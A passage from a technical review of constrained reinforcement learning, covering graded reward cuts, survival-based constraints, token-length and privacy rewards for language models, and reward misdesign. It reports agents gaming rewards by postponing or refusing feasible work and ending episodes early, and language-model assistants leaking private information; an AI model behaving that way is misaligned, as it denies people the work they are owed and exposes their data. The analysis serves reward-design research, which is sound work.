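| 1 | 98% | Practically none |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 60% |

In the successful version, collisions and foot impacts had a cap of 1. For the other constraints, including torque, the limits stayed fixed while the cap rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With a cap of p, even the worst violation in a single step is worthwhile if it raises the return by more than p / (1 − p), which is about 5% at a cap of 0.05 and 33% at 0.25. The robot could therefore cross a limit early in training while learning to walk, but later had to find a way of walking that stayed within it. Violations that continue for many steps reduce the return much more, because the cuts multiply.

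The comparison with N-P3O is less decisive than it looks from the numbers, because Chane-Sane and colleagues reproduced N-P3O themselves and had to turn two of the constraints into rewards. Without that change, it had trouble converging.

### What the agent is maximising

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) identifies the constrained problem that such a method solves. It assigns each step a **continuation probability** α, which is 1 when no limit is broken and lower when one is. The reward r becomes αr and the discount factor γ becomes γα. Constraints as Terminations has this form, with α = 1 − δ.

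In their own experiments they used

α = e^(−λ × sum of the violations)

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.2 and the two scaled violations above, 0.05 and 0.6, α is e^(−0.13), or 0.878. Fixing the small memory overload would raise it to 0.887, so every violation now counts. The drawback is that many small ones can add up to a large cut.

Multiplying later rewards by γ is equivalent to stopping at a random time, with probability 1 − γ after each step. Suppose the agent also survives each step only with probability α. Milosevic and colleagues consider the constrained problem of maximising the expected reward at the stopping time, counting it only if the agent has survived, while keeping the probability of survival above some level. They prove that the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint is a constant added to every reward before the cut.

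Suppose γ = 0.9. A careful policy earns 1 per step and breaks no limit, while a careless one earns 3 per step but has α = 0.9 at every step.

| Constant added to the reward | Careful policy | Careless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14.2 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 23.7 |

With cuts, adding a constant to the reward favours the policy that survives longer, whereas without them it would raise both returns equally. Any constant above 0.8 makes the careful policy better. The constant k in zeroed rewards had the same effect. A reward written as "1 minus effort" therefore already includes an incentive to survive.

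A limit on survival probability is weaker than a hard constraint, even in the strictest version, where α is 0 after any violation. With γ = 0.99, a policy that breaks no limit for 500 steps and then breaks one at every step still has a survival probability of 99.3%, because the random stopping time nearly always comes before step 500.

### Where survival fits and where a budget is needed

As with zeroed rewards, a continuation probability can't enforce an exact budget unless the state includes the accumulated cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove this with an example in which the budget is 1 and the first action has a cost of either 0 or 1 but leads to the same state. A second action with a cost of 1 then stays within the budget in the first case and exceeds it in the second, but the continuation probability α has to be the same in both because the state is the same.

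Survival is also a poor measure of the size of rare violations. With λ = 1, survival is about 90% whether the agent incurs a cost of 1 in 16% of episodes, averaging 0.16, or a cost of 10,000 in 10% of episodes, averaging 1,000. Once α is almost 0, making the violation worse has almost no further effect on the agent's reward.

The method did well on simulated human walking, with models of up to 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscle effort, and the limits covered walking speed, joint torques, the force of each step and the number of active muscles. These limits suit a survival constraint because exceeding one means the gait is going wrong at that moment, not that the walker is using up an allowance. With three training runs per model, the best gaits matched human data about as well as those of a specialised method that adjusts its effort penalty during training (62.9% against 64.6% on the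 largest model), and training was steadier. The researchers had to search extensively for suitable limits.

They normally raised λ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5% of training. In a simpler version with only a speed limit, they also tested removing this ramp, which changed early training but made little difference by the end. The ramp could still help with 60 constraints, where a strict start can prevent learning altogether. Chane-Sane and colleagues did not compare their rising cap with a constant one of 0.25.

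Results were mixed on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. This table shows results after a million training steps for AS-SAC, one version of the method, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that limits average cost.

| Task | AS-SAC: return | AS-SAC: cost | CPO: return | CPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 2,779 | 0.4 | 1,522 | 20.0 |
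| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,608 | 0.2 | 1,163 | 18.2 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 25.6 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 32.8 |
| CarButton (navigation) | 0.1 | 311 | −0.8 | 41.0 |

On the running tasks, AS-SAC earned more reward while using almost none of its budget. An agent that can use the whole budget may do even better. The best published result for Ant was a return of 3,297 at a cost of 23.6, after ten times as many steps.

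On CarButton, no method met the limit, but AS-SAC missed it by far more than the other method shown here. Changing the strength λ didn't help. With λ = 0.005 the agent earned a reward of 11.3 but far exceeded the limit, with a cost of 232, and with λ = 0.1 it had zero cost but earned no reward. PointGoal needed more training, and after three million steps AS-SAC earned 18.1 at a cost of 23.3.

Milosevic and colleagues propose a check for whether a survival limit can substitute for a budget, based on how the accumulated cost is distributed. Ant and HalfCheetah came close to the required pattern, but CarButton did not. On three other tasks, including PointGoal, violations were too rare for the check to be conclusive. Failing the check is a warning, but the method may still meet the limit.

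### How a running maximum can hide a tight limit

Several recent robotics projects have used Constraints as Terminations, and one found a flaw that designers of allocation rewards could easily encounter. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation.

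While gripping, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second. But it has to approach at about 0.1 metres per second, so the running maximum of the excess over that limit settles near 0.09. A dangerous excess of 0.01 during the grip is then only 11% of the maximum and, with the reward cut capped at 0.25, reduces the reward by about 3%.

Splitting the constraint in two solved this. A loose speed limit always applies, and a tight one applies only while the arms touch the debris. The tight limit has its own running maximum, which the approach phase can't inflate. The same excess now cuts the reward by about 50%, partly because the cap was also raised to 0.5. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials with the split, compared with 23.8% when a single constraint switched between the two limits but kept one running maximum.

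Chane-Sane and colleagues also applied their walking-style constraints only on flat ground, where they were meant to apply. On a real obstacle course, their robot got past 79% of obstacles, compared with 34% when the style constraints applied everywhere.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that cutting the reward also shrinks any penalties inside it. If the reward includes a penalty of 2 for high power use and a violation halves the total, the penalty falls to 1 just when the robot breaks a constraint. They recommend replacing such penalties with bonuses that are never negative, such as a bonus for low power use. Their simulated lunar robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, spent as little as a tenth of the time over its soft limits as one trained without constraints, and it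 broke no hard limit. Its gripper had an average position error of 3.2 cm, compared with 4 cm for the version in Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025), *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

They also say that soft limits are strong preferences, not guarantees, since the best policy will accept some violations whenever the gain is large enough. They describe a cap of 1 as removing all later reward after any violation, but the formula does this only when the violation reaches its running maximum, and a violation half that size removes half of the later reward.

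### Using graded cuts for allocation

All these experiments involve robots or simulated bodies, so applying the results to allocation is an inference. It seems most reasonable for bandwidth, because a slight overload slows traffic only slightly and ends when the traffic does, and the agent can learn to relieve it. The spacecraft result suggests keeping separate running maxima for busy and quiet periods, so that large overloads at peak times don't hide small ones at night.

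The case for graded penalties is less clear for memory, because a task that needs 1 MB too much may fail just as completely as one that needs 100 MB too much. In a simulator, graded penalties can still help the agent learn which placements nearly fit, but the deployed system should check that each task fits before placing it.

The method fits disclosure limits worst. Baccour and colleagues' measurements implied a cap of two first-layer maps per device for pictures of cars. If the agent sometimes puts all 64 maps on one device early in training, the running maximum of the violation becomes 62. A device with four maps then exceeds the cap by only 2, so with the cut limited to 0.25, the agent loses 0.8% of its return for exposing the picture.

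Measuring the violation by SSIM raises the cut to 12%. Four maps score 0.69, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.4 by 0.29. If all 64 maps would score 0.99, the largest excess is 0.59. Even with the larger cut, the agent would still accept the leak for a gain of more than 14%.

The two-task example has the same problem. Suppose private task 1 would earn 2 on the untrusted device B if there were no limits. Sending task 1 to B and task 2 to A then earns 5, or 3.75 after a 25% cut, while the feasible plan earns 1.5. The cut would have to exceed 70% to prevent the leak.

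A larger cap could achieve that, but grading would still lack its main benefit, which is helping an agent get back within a limit. A disclosure can't be undone, because deleting the maps later doesn't erase what the device's owner has already seen.

It therefore makes sense to mask placements that would break a privacy cap and keep graded cuts for reversible overloads. The debris-capture spacecraft's program similarly suppressed arm movements at a distance, so that the spacecraft couldn't grab the debris and pull it in, and used graded cuts for limits on force and speed.

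## Length and disclosure limits in training language models

Training a language model poses the same design problem as task placement. The action is the model's whole answer, the resource limit is a cap on the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the privacy limit is a rule about what the model may reveal. Many models now learn mathematics and programming from rewards that a program computes by comparing the model's answer with a known solution or running a test on it.

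The reward arrives only when the answer is finished, so zeroing it removes all reward for the episode. The model can't give up one reward to collect a larger one later, but the risk of sparse reward is greater.

### When every answer in a group scores zero

A common training method is **group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, a policy-gradient method that gets its baseline from a group of answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

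advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As with any baseline, answers that score above it become more likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight responses in a group earn 0, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸). A strict token limit can reduce even a capable model's success rate to that level. For example, a model that solves a problem 40% of the time, but fits only one in 40 of those solutions within the limit, succeeds 1% of the time.

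*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces such groups. The program discards every question whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. The researchers used 16 answers per question and 512 questions per batch. With a 1% success rate on every question, the program would have to generate about 3,400 groups to fill one batch.

Resampling was introduced mainly because the model was getting more and more questions entirely right. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the changes, although it was measured on top of all the others. In a separate test on a baseline setup, training with resampling reached the same score sooner, even though it required generating extra answers.

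Resampling keeps the batch full, but the model still learns nothing from a question it never solves. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on the same filter and gives more weight to difficult questions.

### Three ways to enforce a token limit

A program can enforce a token limit exactly by stopping the model when it reaches the limit. Training is meant to get the model to finish its answer by then.

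Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, use a plain zeroed reward. The program cuts the answer off at L tokens and gives

R = 1 if the remaining text contains a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

They told the model the limit in its instructions and trained it with GRPO on 2,470 competition problems. A limit far below the model's usual length would give nearly every answer zero reward, so they also tried lowering it in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they continued from the version with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on a validation set.

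These are the average accuracy and answer length on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Limit of 2,000 from the start | Limit tightened in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

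The zeroed reward roughly halved the length of the answers at little or no cost in accuracy. Staging helped the two small models but not the large one. (The staged models also went through three rounds of training instead of one, which may explain some of the difference.)

None of these models learned to stay within the limit, though. They could use up to 32,768 tokens during testing, and even the shortest average in the table is well above 2,000. The first model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems after all three stages. Hou and colleagues see this as a good sign because the model can still reason at length about hard problems.

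The reward probably explains much of the overrun. If the model can't solve a problem within 2,000 tokens, all its answers score 0 whether or not they stay within the limit, so GRPO makes no update from them. The limit therefore has the least effect on these problems, which are also the ones where the model exceeds it most.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, grade the reward instead. They put a token budget between 100 and 4,000 in each question and trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a budget of N tokens and an answer of n tokens, the rewards are

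L1-Exact: R = correct − α × |N − n|

L1-Max: R = correct × clip(α × (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. L1-Exact should match the budget, while L1-Max only has to stay within it. The researchers set α to 0.0003 for L1-Exact. With the same α, L1-Max earns 0.5 for a correct answer that uses exactly its budget and 0.35 for one that exceeds it by 500 tokens. The reward reaches 0 at an overrun of about 1,670 tokens. For a budget of 512, a correct answer could be almost three times too long and still earn 0.2.

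Under this reward, a model does better by exceeding the token budget whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Suppose the model can solve a problem 50% of the time by stopping at the limit, or 80% of the time by writing 500 more tokens. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit and 0.35 with the extra tokens. Stopping therefore earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and overrunning earns 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, so the best policy is to overrun. Under ThinkPrune's reward, the longer answers would earn nothing.

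A hard length cutoff leaves GRPO without a gradient when every answer in a group overruns. Aggarwal and Welleck argue that GRPO needs a gradual penalty for this reason, but ThinkPrune learned from a hard cutoff, so enough answers evidently fitted within its limits. L1-Max also gets no signal when every answer is wrong, because it multiplies the length factor by correctness. L1-Exact subtracts its length penalty, so it can learn about length even from wrong answers.

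GRPO's scaling can also exaggerate small differences in a graded reward. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are correct, but four are 20 tokens longer than the rest. The rewards differ by 0.006, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong.

L1-Max was as accurate as a version of the same model trained without a length target. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a method that cuts off the reasoning at the budget and forces an immediate answer. On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the budget, but long and short answers cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this, was 18%. Neither figure measures how many answers exceeded the budget. On general-knowledge questions,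 the average error was about 40%.

The same rewards work at a larger scale. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company NAVER trained its reasoning model with L1-Exact for about 300 steps and then with L1-Max for about 100, using budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

*DAPO* puts the grading below the limit. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, and the last 4,096 of those are a warning zone:

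length penalty = 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then falling in a straight line to −1 at 20,480

The program adds this length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, earns 0.5.

To compare the three rewards, suppose each has a limit of 4,000 tokens and DAPO's warning zone starts at 3,000.

| Answer | ThinkPrune | L1-Max | DAPO |
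|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,500 tokens | 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Would be correct after 4,500 tokens | 0 | 0.35 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Of the three rewards, only DAPO's penalizes running out of tokens more than giving a wrong answer in time. This gives the model a reason to stop even when it can't solve the problem, so DAPO's reward is the best suited to a hard limit.

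The researchers instead wanted the model to reason at length. They saw the limit mainly as a source of misleading rewards, because a flat punishment for truncated answers also punishes long but sound reasoning. Ignoring truncated answers during training raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41%. These results show that a flat punishment can hurt accuracy, but they don't show which treatment best keeps answers within the limit.

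### A fixed penalty that ends the attempt

Sometimes the model has to choose from a short list, as in task placement. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in chess, using a method called **verbalized action masking**. The instructions list the allowed moves, and the model must name one of them. A legal move earns a score between 0 and 1 from a chess engine. A move outside the list, or an answer the program can't read, brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt.

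The model can still write an illegal move despite the list, whereas an ordinary mask would prevent it. The penalty has to be below 0 because even the best legal move in a lost position may score close to 0, and a zeroed reward would then make an illegal move almost as good. Ending the attempt after an illegal move adds little, since the model chooses only one move per attempt and has no later rewards to lose.

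In theory, as the researchers point out, an infinite penalty would turn the list into a hard mask. GRPO's scaling prevents a large penalty from working that way in practice. Suppose a group has three good answers that earn 1, four poor ones that earn 0, and one that breaks the rule. These are the advantages for different penalties:

| Reward for the violation | Good answer | Poor answer | Violation |
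|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| −1 | 1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| −100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −2.65 |

Increasing the penalty from 1 to 100 makes the violation's advantage only about 40% larger in magnitude, because the advantage of a single answer in a group of eight can't go below −2.65. The difference between the advantages of good and poor answers almost disappears, and the update makes both more likely. With GRPO, a penalty about as large as the ordinary rewards is therefore enough to separate violations from poor answers, and a much larger one removes most of the training signal for the task.

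The list also provides another way to handle groups of answers from which the model learns nothing. If none of the sampled answers contains the best move, the program removes the moves already tried and samples again from the shorter list. With this pruning, a 3-billion-parameter model solved more chess puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO. Both used the same rules for valid answers, so the experiment measures the benefit of pruning, not of the penalty.

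### What a model may reveal

An assistant that writes messages for its user often has access to information that the recipient shouldn't see. The theory of **contextual integrity** defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where what is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about and why it is shared. For example, a restaurant needs to know the number of guests but not the host's medical history.

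Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward. They had GPT-4 write several hundred small tasks, each with some items the message must contain and some it must not. The model first reasons about which items are appropriate and then writes the message. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, gives the reward as

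R = share of required items included − share of forbidden items revealed

A program searches the message for keywords to find both shares. If the model leaves out the markers that separate its reasoning from its message, it receives a reward of −1.

Suppose the user wants to make a restaurant booking. The required items are a name, a date and the number of guests, and the forbidden ones are a bank reference and a diabetes diagnosis. The model writes a message that includes all three required items but mentions the diabetes. This table compares the reward for that message and some alternatives with a zeroed reward, which is the share of required items included if the message reveals nothing forbidden, and zero otherwise.

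| Message | Lan and colleagues' reward | Zeroed reward |
|---|---|---|
| All required items, nothing forbidden | 1 | 1 |
| All required items and the diabetes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the name | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| All required items, but no markers | −1 | 0 |

The same message scores highest under both rewards, but they score imperfect messages differently, and most of what a model writes early in training is imperfect. The graded reward gives a higher score to the message that reveals the diabetes than to the one that gives only a name, and it scores a message with a formatting mistake far below either.

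The choice between a graded and a zeroed reward also matters when the model isn't sure whether it may share an item. Suppose the item is either one of three required items or one of ten forbidden ones, and the model has handled all the others correctly. Under the graded reward, including the item adds 1/3 if it is required and subtracts 1/10 if it is forbidden, so the model should include it whenever the chance that it is required is above 23%. Under the zeroed reward, that chance has to be above 75%. The graded reward also penalizes each disclosure less as the number of secrets grows, which is the opposite of what someone with a lot to protect needs.

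Lan and colleagues did not test a stricter, all-or-nothing reward, but it might not have been too sparse to learn from. Before training, 30% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's messages included everything required and nothing forbidden. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of 16 messages would contain no perfect message. The smallest model's rate was 5%, so about 46% of its groups would contain none. Both percentages of groups would be higher in practice, because some tasks are harder than others.

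Training with their reward raised the share of perfect messages from 30% to 48% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 25% to 73% for a Mistral model of similar size. They also tested the models on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out tasks with tools such as email. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports the share of final actions that leaked something sensitive, shown here with a helpfulness score from 0 to 3 in brackets:

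| Model | Original | With instructions to reason about privacy | With training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% (1.78) | 28.8% (1.17) | 31.1% (1.84) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% (1.99) | 44.8% (2.13) | 33.7% (2.08) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% (1.05) | 21.3% (1.29) | 18.5% (1.18) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% (2.37) | 42.8% (2.27) | 33.9% (2.30) |

Training reduced leaks by about a third in three of the four models without making them much less helpful. It did not reduce leaks in Llama, and the improved models still leaked in about a third of cases.

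Weighting forbidden items four times as heavily as required ones reduced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's leakage only slightly, from 33.7% to 32.3%.

The keyword search is another weakness. In one of the dissertation's examples, the forbidden keyword for a medical note is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee". If the program looks for that exact string, a message that mentions diabetes in ordinary words loses no reward. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) replaces keywords with a reward based on 599 people's judgements about what an assistant should have shared.

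### Newer methods and current models

*It Takes Two* (2026) argues that a single score is too coarse to teach a model what to share, because it doesn't distinguish leaving out something necessary from revealing something private. In its method, SelfCI, the model explains why each item is or isn't appropriate to share. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the explanations for the allowed items and the other given those for the forbidden items. The model learns to match both teachers token by token, so it gets feedback throughout the message instead of one score at the end.

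For comparison, the researchers retrained seven models with Lan and colleagues' reward. SelfCI produced the highest share of perfect messages in all seven. For Qwen3-4B, that share rose from 26% before training to 27% with the reward and 57% with SelfCI, while leakage on PrivacyLens fell from 41% to 38% with the reward and 32% with SelfCI. A version of SelfCI with a single teacher still reached 54% perfect messages, so most of the gain seems to come from the more detailed feedback.

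A graded reward can work very well when the model gains little by breaking the rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, trained a hospital's own model to consult stronger outside models about emergency patients. Its reward is

R = accuracy + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

Discretion is the share of personal details, such as name and employer, that the model keeps from the outside models. Anonymity depends on how many of the 205,504 patients in a registry fit the medical facts the model has sent. The program calculates anonymity over the whole exchange, because facts that are harmless individually can identify a patient when combined. This makes it a cumulative limit, like the cap on feature maps.

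With one of the local models tested, a personal detail got out in 0.2% of cases, compared with 98.0% for a system without this training. The share of cases in which an attacker could narrow the patient down to ten or fewer people fell from 74% to 0%. The reward weights alone don't explain these drops, because revealing one of five personal details in a record lowers the reward by only 0.1, while getting one more of the three medical questions right adds 0.33. But a personal detail such as the patient's employer hardly ever helps with a diagnosis, so the model had little to gain from revealing it.

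The reward also discourages the model from avoiding violations by doing nothing. A model that sends no messages gets fixed scores of 0.9 for discretion and 0.65 for anonymity. Together these add 0.71 to its reward, whereas a consultation that discloses nothing can add up to 0.9.

Larger models still leak private information in ordinary office work. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% among leading models acting as company assistants. Leaks also accumulate with use. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. On the same benchmark, *It Takes Two* reports that a small model leaked about 26% of private attributes at least once in five attempts after 48 tasks. The figure was 21%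 after training with Lan and colleagues' reward and under 5% with SelfCI.

A designer can also add a check outside the model. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker has a language model list each piece of information a message would pass on and decide whether to allow it. In live tests with OpenAI's o3 model, it reduced the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools and from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three. The check resembles a mask, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it can't give the guarantee a memory test gives.

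The check can also happen before the assistant receives any information. The dissertation describes AirGapAgent, in which a separate model decides what the assistant needs for the task and withholds the rest. This prevents the assistant from leaking the withheld information, but also from using anything withheld by mistake.

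## Behaviour the designer did not intend, and tests that reveal it

### Refusing work and ending early

An agent can stay within every limit by never placing a task. If feasible work earns a negative reward and inaction earns 0, this policy also has the highest return. An agent can also avoid negative rewards by ending the episode early, as the agent in the lava maze did by walking into the lava instead of taking more penalised steps.

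Middelhuis, Bukhsh and colleagues (2025), in *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Efficient Resource Allocation*, measured this in six small simulated business processes. An agent assigns workers to cases and tries to keep the cycle time, from a case's arrival to its completion, short. A mask removes infeasible assignments, but the agent can still postpone a decision. The researchers trained agents with PPO on four reward functions and compared them with the best policy, which they computed exactly.

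| Reward | Result with PPO |
|---|---|
| 1 for each completed case | No better than random assignment |
| Minus the cycle time, on completion | No better than random assignment |
| 1 / (1 + cycle time), on completion | Optimal in two processes, disastrous in one |
| Minus the number of open cases × time passed, at every decision | Optimal in one process, far off in three |

The second reward gives the agent a penalty only when it completes a case, though it seems to be the most direct statement of the goal. Middelhuis and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to avoid completing cases. In several processes, the average cycle time was roughly 50 to 70 times the optimum.

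Discounting probably made this worse. The discount factor used with this reward was 0.999. If the agent makes one decision per unit of time and finishes a case after 10 units, the discounted penalty, measured from the start, is about 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. If it delays the case for 10,000 units, the penalty is 1,000 times larger before discounting but only about 0.45 after it.

The third reward is positive for every completed case, but it overvalues very short ones. Two cases that take 1 and 10 units earn a total of 0.59, while two 5-unit cases earn a total of 0.33, even though their average time is shorter. In one process, the agent completed only one of the two activities, and the average cycle time rose from 5.8 to about 2,000.

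The signs of this behaviour are a growing queue and many postponements when the agent could have assigned someone. Middelhuis and colleagues separate these voluntary postponements from forced ones, a distinction worth recording in any log. The mask keeps the violation rate at zero, so that rate can't reveal the behaviour.

The fourth reward fixes this by applying the penalty while cases are open instead of when they finish. Ten cases left open for five units of time add a penalty of 50, whatever the agent does with them afterwards. Since the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate times the average cycle time, the best policy under this reward also has the shortest average cycle time. PPO still learned poorly from this reward, but the paper's own algorithm, which simulates the outcome of each possible action 100 times before choosing one, matched the optimum with it in all six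 processes.

When some refusals are right, the designer has to distinguish them from unnecessary ones. *Reinforcement Learning-based Admission Control in Delay-sensitive Service Systems* (2020) minimizes only unnecessary rejections, while limiting the probability of long delays. This requires knowing how long a rejected job would have taken, which a simulator can compute.

*Update for Decisions, Not Freshness* (2026) gives each outcome its own score, before a small charge for delay and data transfer:

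| | Task could meet its deadline | Task could not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | +96 | −400 |
| Agent refuses | −120 | +80 |

If the chance of meeting the deadline is q, accepting a task earns 496q − 400 on average and refusing it earns 80 − 200q. The agent should therefore accept when q is above 69%. A designer can calculate this threshold before training and check whether it is sensible. Refusing every task also earns a positive return when fewer than 40% of tasks could meet their deadlines, so a positive return during an overload doesn't show that the agent is completing any tasks.

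Self-driving research shows how hard it is to avoid both inaction and recklessness. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions and could calculate returns for nine. Seven gave a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate above which staying parked would give the higher return. Even for the strictest reward function, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate of crashes per kilometre for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

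A larger collision penalty would correct the ranking, but an agent early in training crashes so often that it may learn not to move. In the earlier ten-step example, an agent that succeeded in 60% of attempts did better by doing nothing once the penalty exceeded 15. That threshold rises to 40 at a success rate of 80% and to 190 at 95%. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The designer should judge the agent by the true weight throughout.

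### When every violation costs the same

A zeroed reward ranks feasible actions above violations but treats all violations the same. This matters when no feasible action exists. Suppose a private feature map must go to one of three devices. Device A would exceed its bandwidth limit by 5%, device B has already reached its privacy cap, and device C has both problems. The agent receives zero whichever device it chooses.

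| Action | Zeroed reward | Penalties of 1 for overload and 100 for exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Overload A slightly | 0 | −1 |
| Expose the image on B | 0 | −100 |
| Do both on C | 0 | −101 |
| Decline the request | 0 | −0.5 |

With the zeroed reward, when the bandwidth limit can't be met, breaking the privacy cap as well doesn't lower the reward any further. Any small difference elsewhere then determines which placement scores highest. If the program subtracts delay and B is a few milliseconds faster than A, B scores highest of the remaining placements, even though it exposes the picture.

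When VGG requests didn't fit, RL-DistPrivacy's agent broke either resource limits or privacy limits. A designer can test for this by counting each kind of violation separately as the load rises. If privacy violations rise along with resource violations, the agent probably isn't treating them differently.

Weighting the penalties makes one exposure worse than any number of overloads in a layer, provided the weights are far enough apart. An agent could overload a link at each of a layer's 64 placements, so if the penalty for each overload is 1, the penalty for one exposure must be more than 64. Otherwise the agent could do better by exposing one map to avoid many overloads.

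A ranked rule avoids that calculation. The program first keeps the actions with the fewest exposures, then those with the least overload, and finally compares rewards. This is easy when the program can count violations before acting, but harder with learned estimates, because a meaningless difference between exposure risks of 1.00% and 1.01% would override both overload and reward. The program therefore needs a tolerance within which it treats two risks as equal.

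Adding a reject action isn't enough if rejecting earns 0, the same as a violation. Rejecting has to earn more than a violation and less than a feasible placement, as in the right-hand column.

Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, measured the harm done by giving the same penalty to failures of different severity. Their agent sends each task to a nearby server or to a distant cloud. In the smallest of four systems, critical tasks have a time limit of 50 milliseconds and analytics tasks have a limit of 90. The operator considers a late critical task five times as bad as a late analytics task, and weights them 10 and 2. A reward that ignores task class uses the average weight, 6, for both.

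A critical task can meet its time limit only if at most one task is ahead of it on the server, while an analytics task can have up to four ahead of it. If late tasks of both classes carry the same penalty, a perfect learner minimizes the total number of late tasks and gains little by keeping a queue short for critical ones. Across the four systems, the operator's cost under the best policy for this class-blind reward was 65% to 118% above the optimum.

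Using the operator's weights as penalties still understates the relative importance of critical tasks when tasks that finish on time earn a bonus, because a late task also loses the bonus. With a bonus of 1, a late critical task loses 10 + 1 = 11 and a late analytics task loses 2 + 1 = 3, so the ratio is 3.7 instead of 5. Penalties of 10.67 and 1.33 restore the ratio, since 11.67 is five times 2.33, and keep the average penalty at 6. With penalties corrected for the bonus, the best policy came within 0.13% of the optimum. The completion constant k in a zeroed reward also narrows the ratio, because it adds the same amount to the loss from every violation.

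### Passing the privacy test but exposing the image

RL-DistPrivacy caps how many feature maps from one layer a single device can receive during a single request. The cap is meant to prevent anyone from reconstructing the picture, but this can fail in at least three ways even when the cap holds at every step.

Devices can pool what they hold. Baccour and colleagues treat every device as a possible attacker, but each one works alone. Their measurements for larger numbers of maps give an idea of what two cooperating devices could recover at a tolerance of 0.4, if pooled maps are as informative as the same number on one device:

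| Pictures (first layer) | Maps on each device | SSIM, one device | SSIM, two devices pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 8 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

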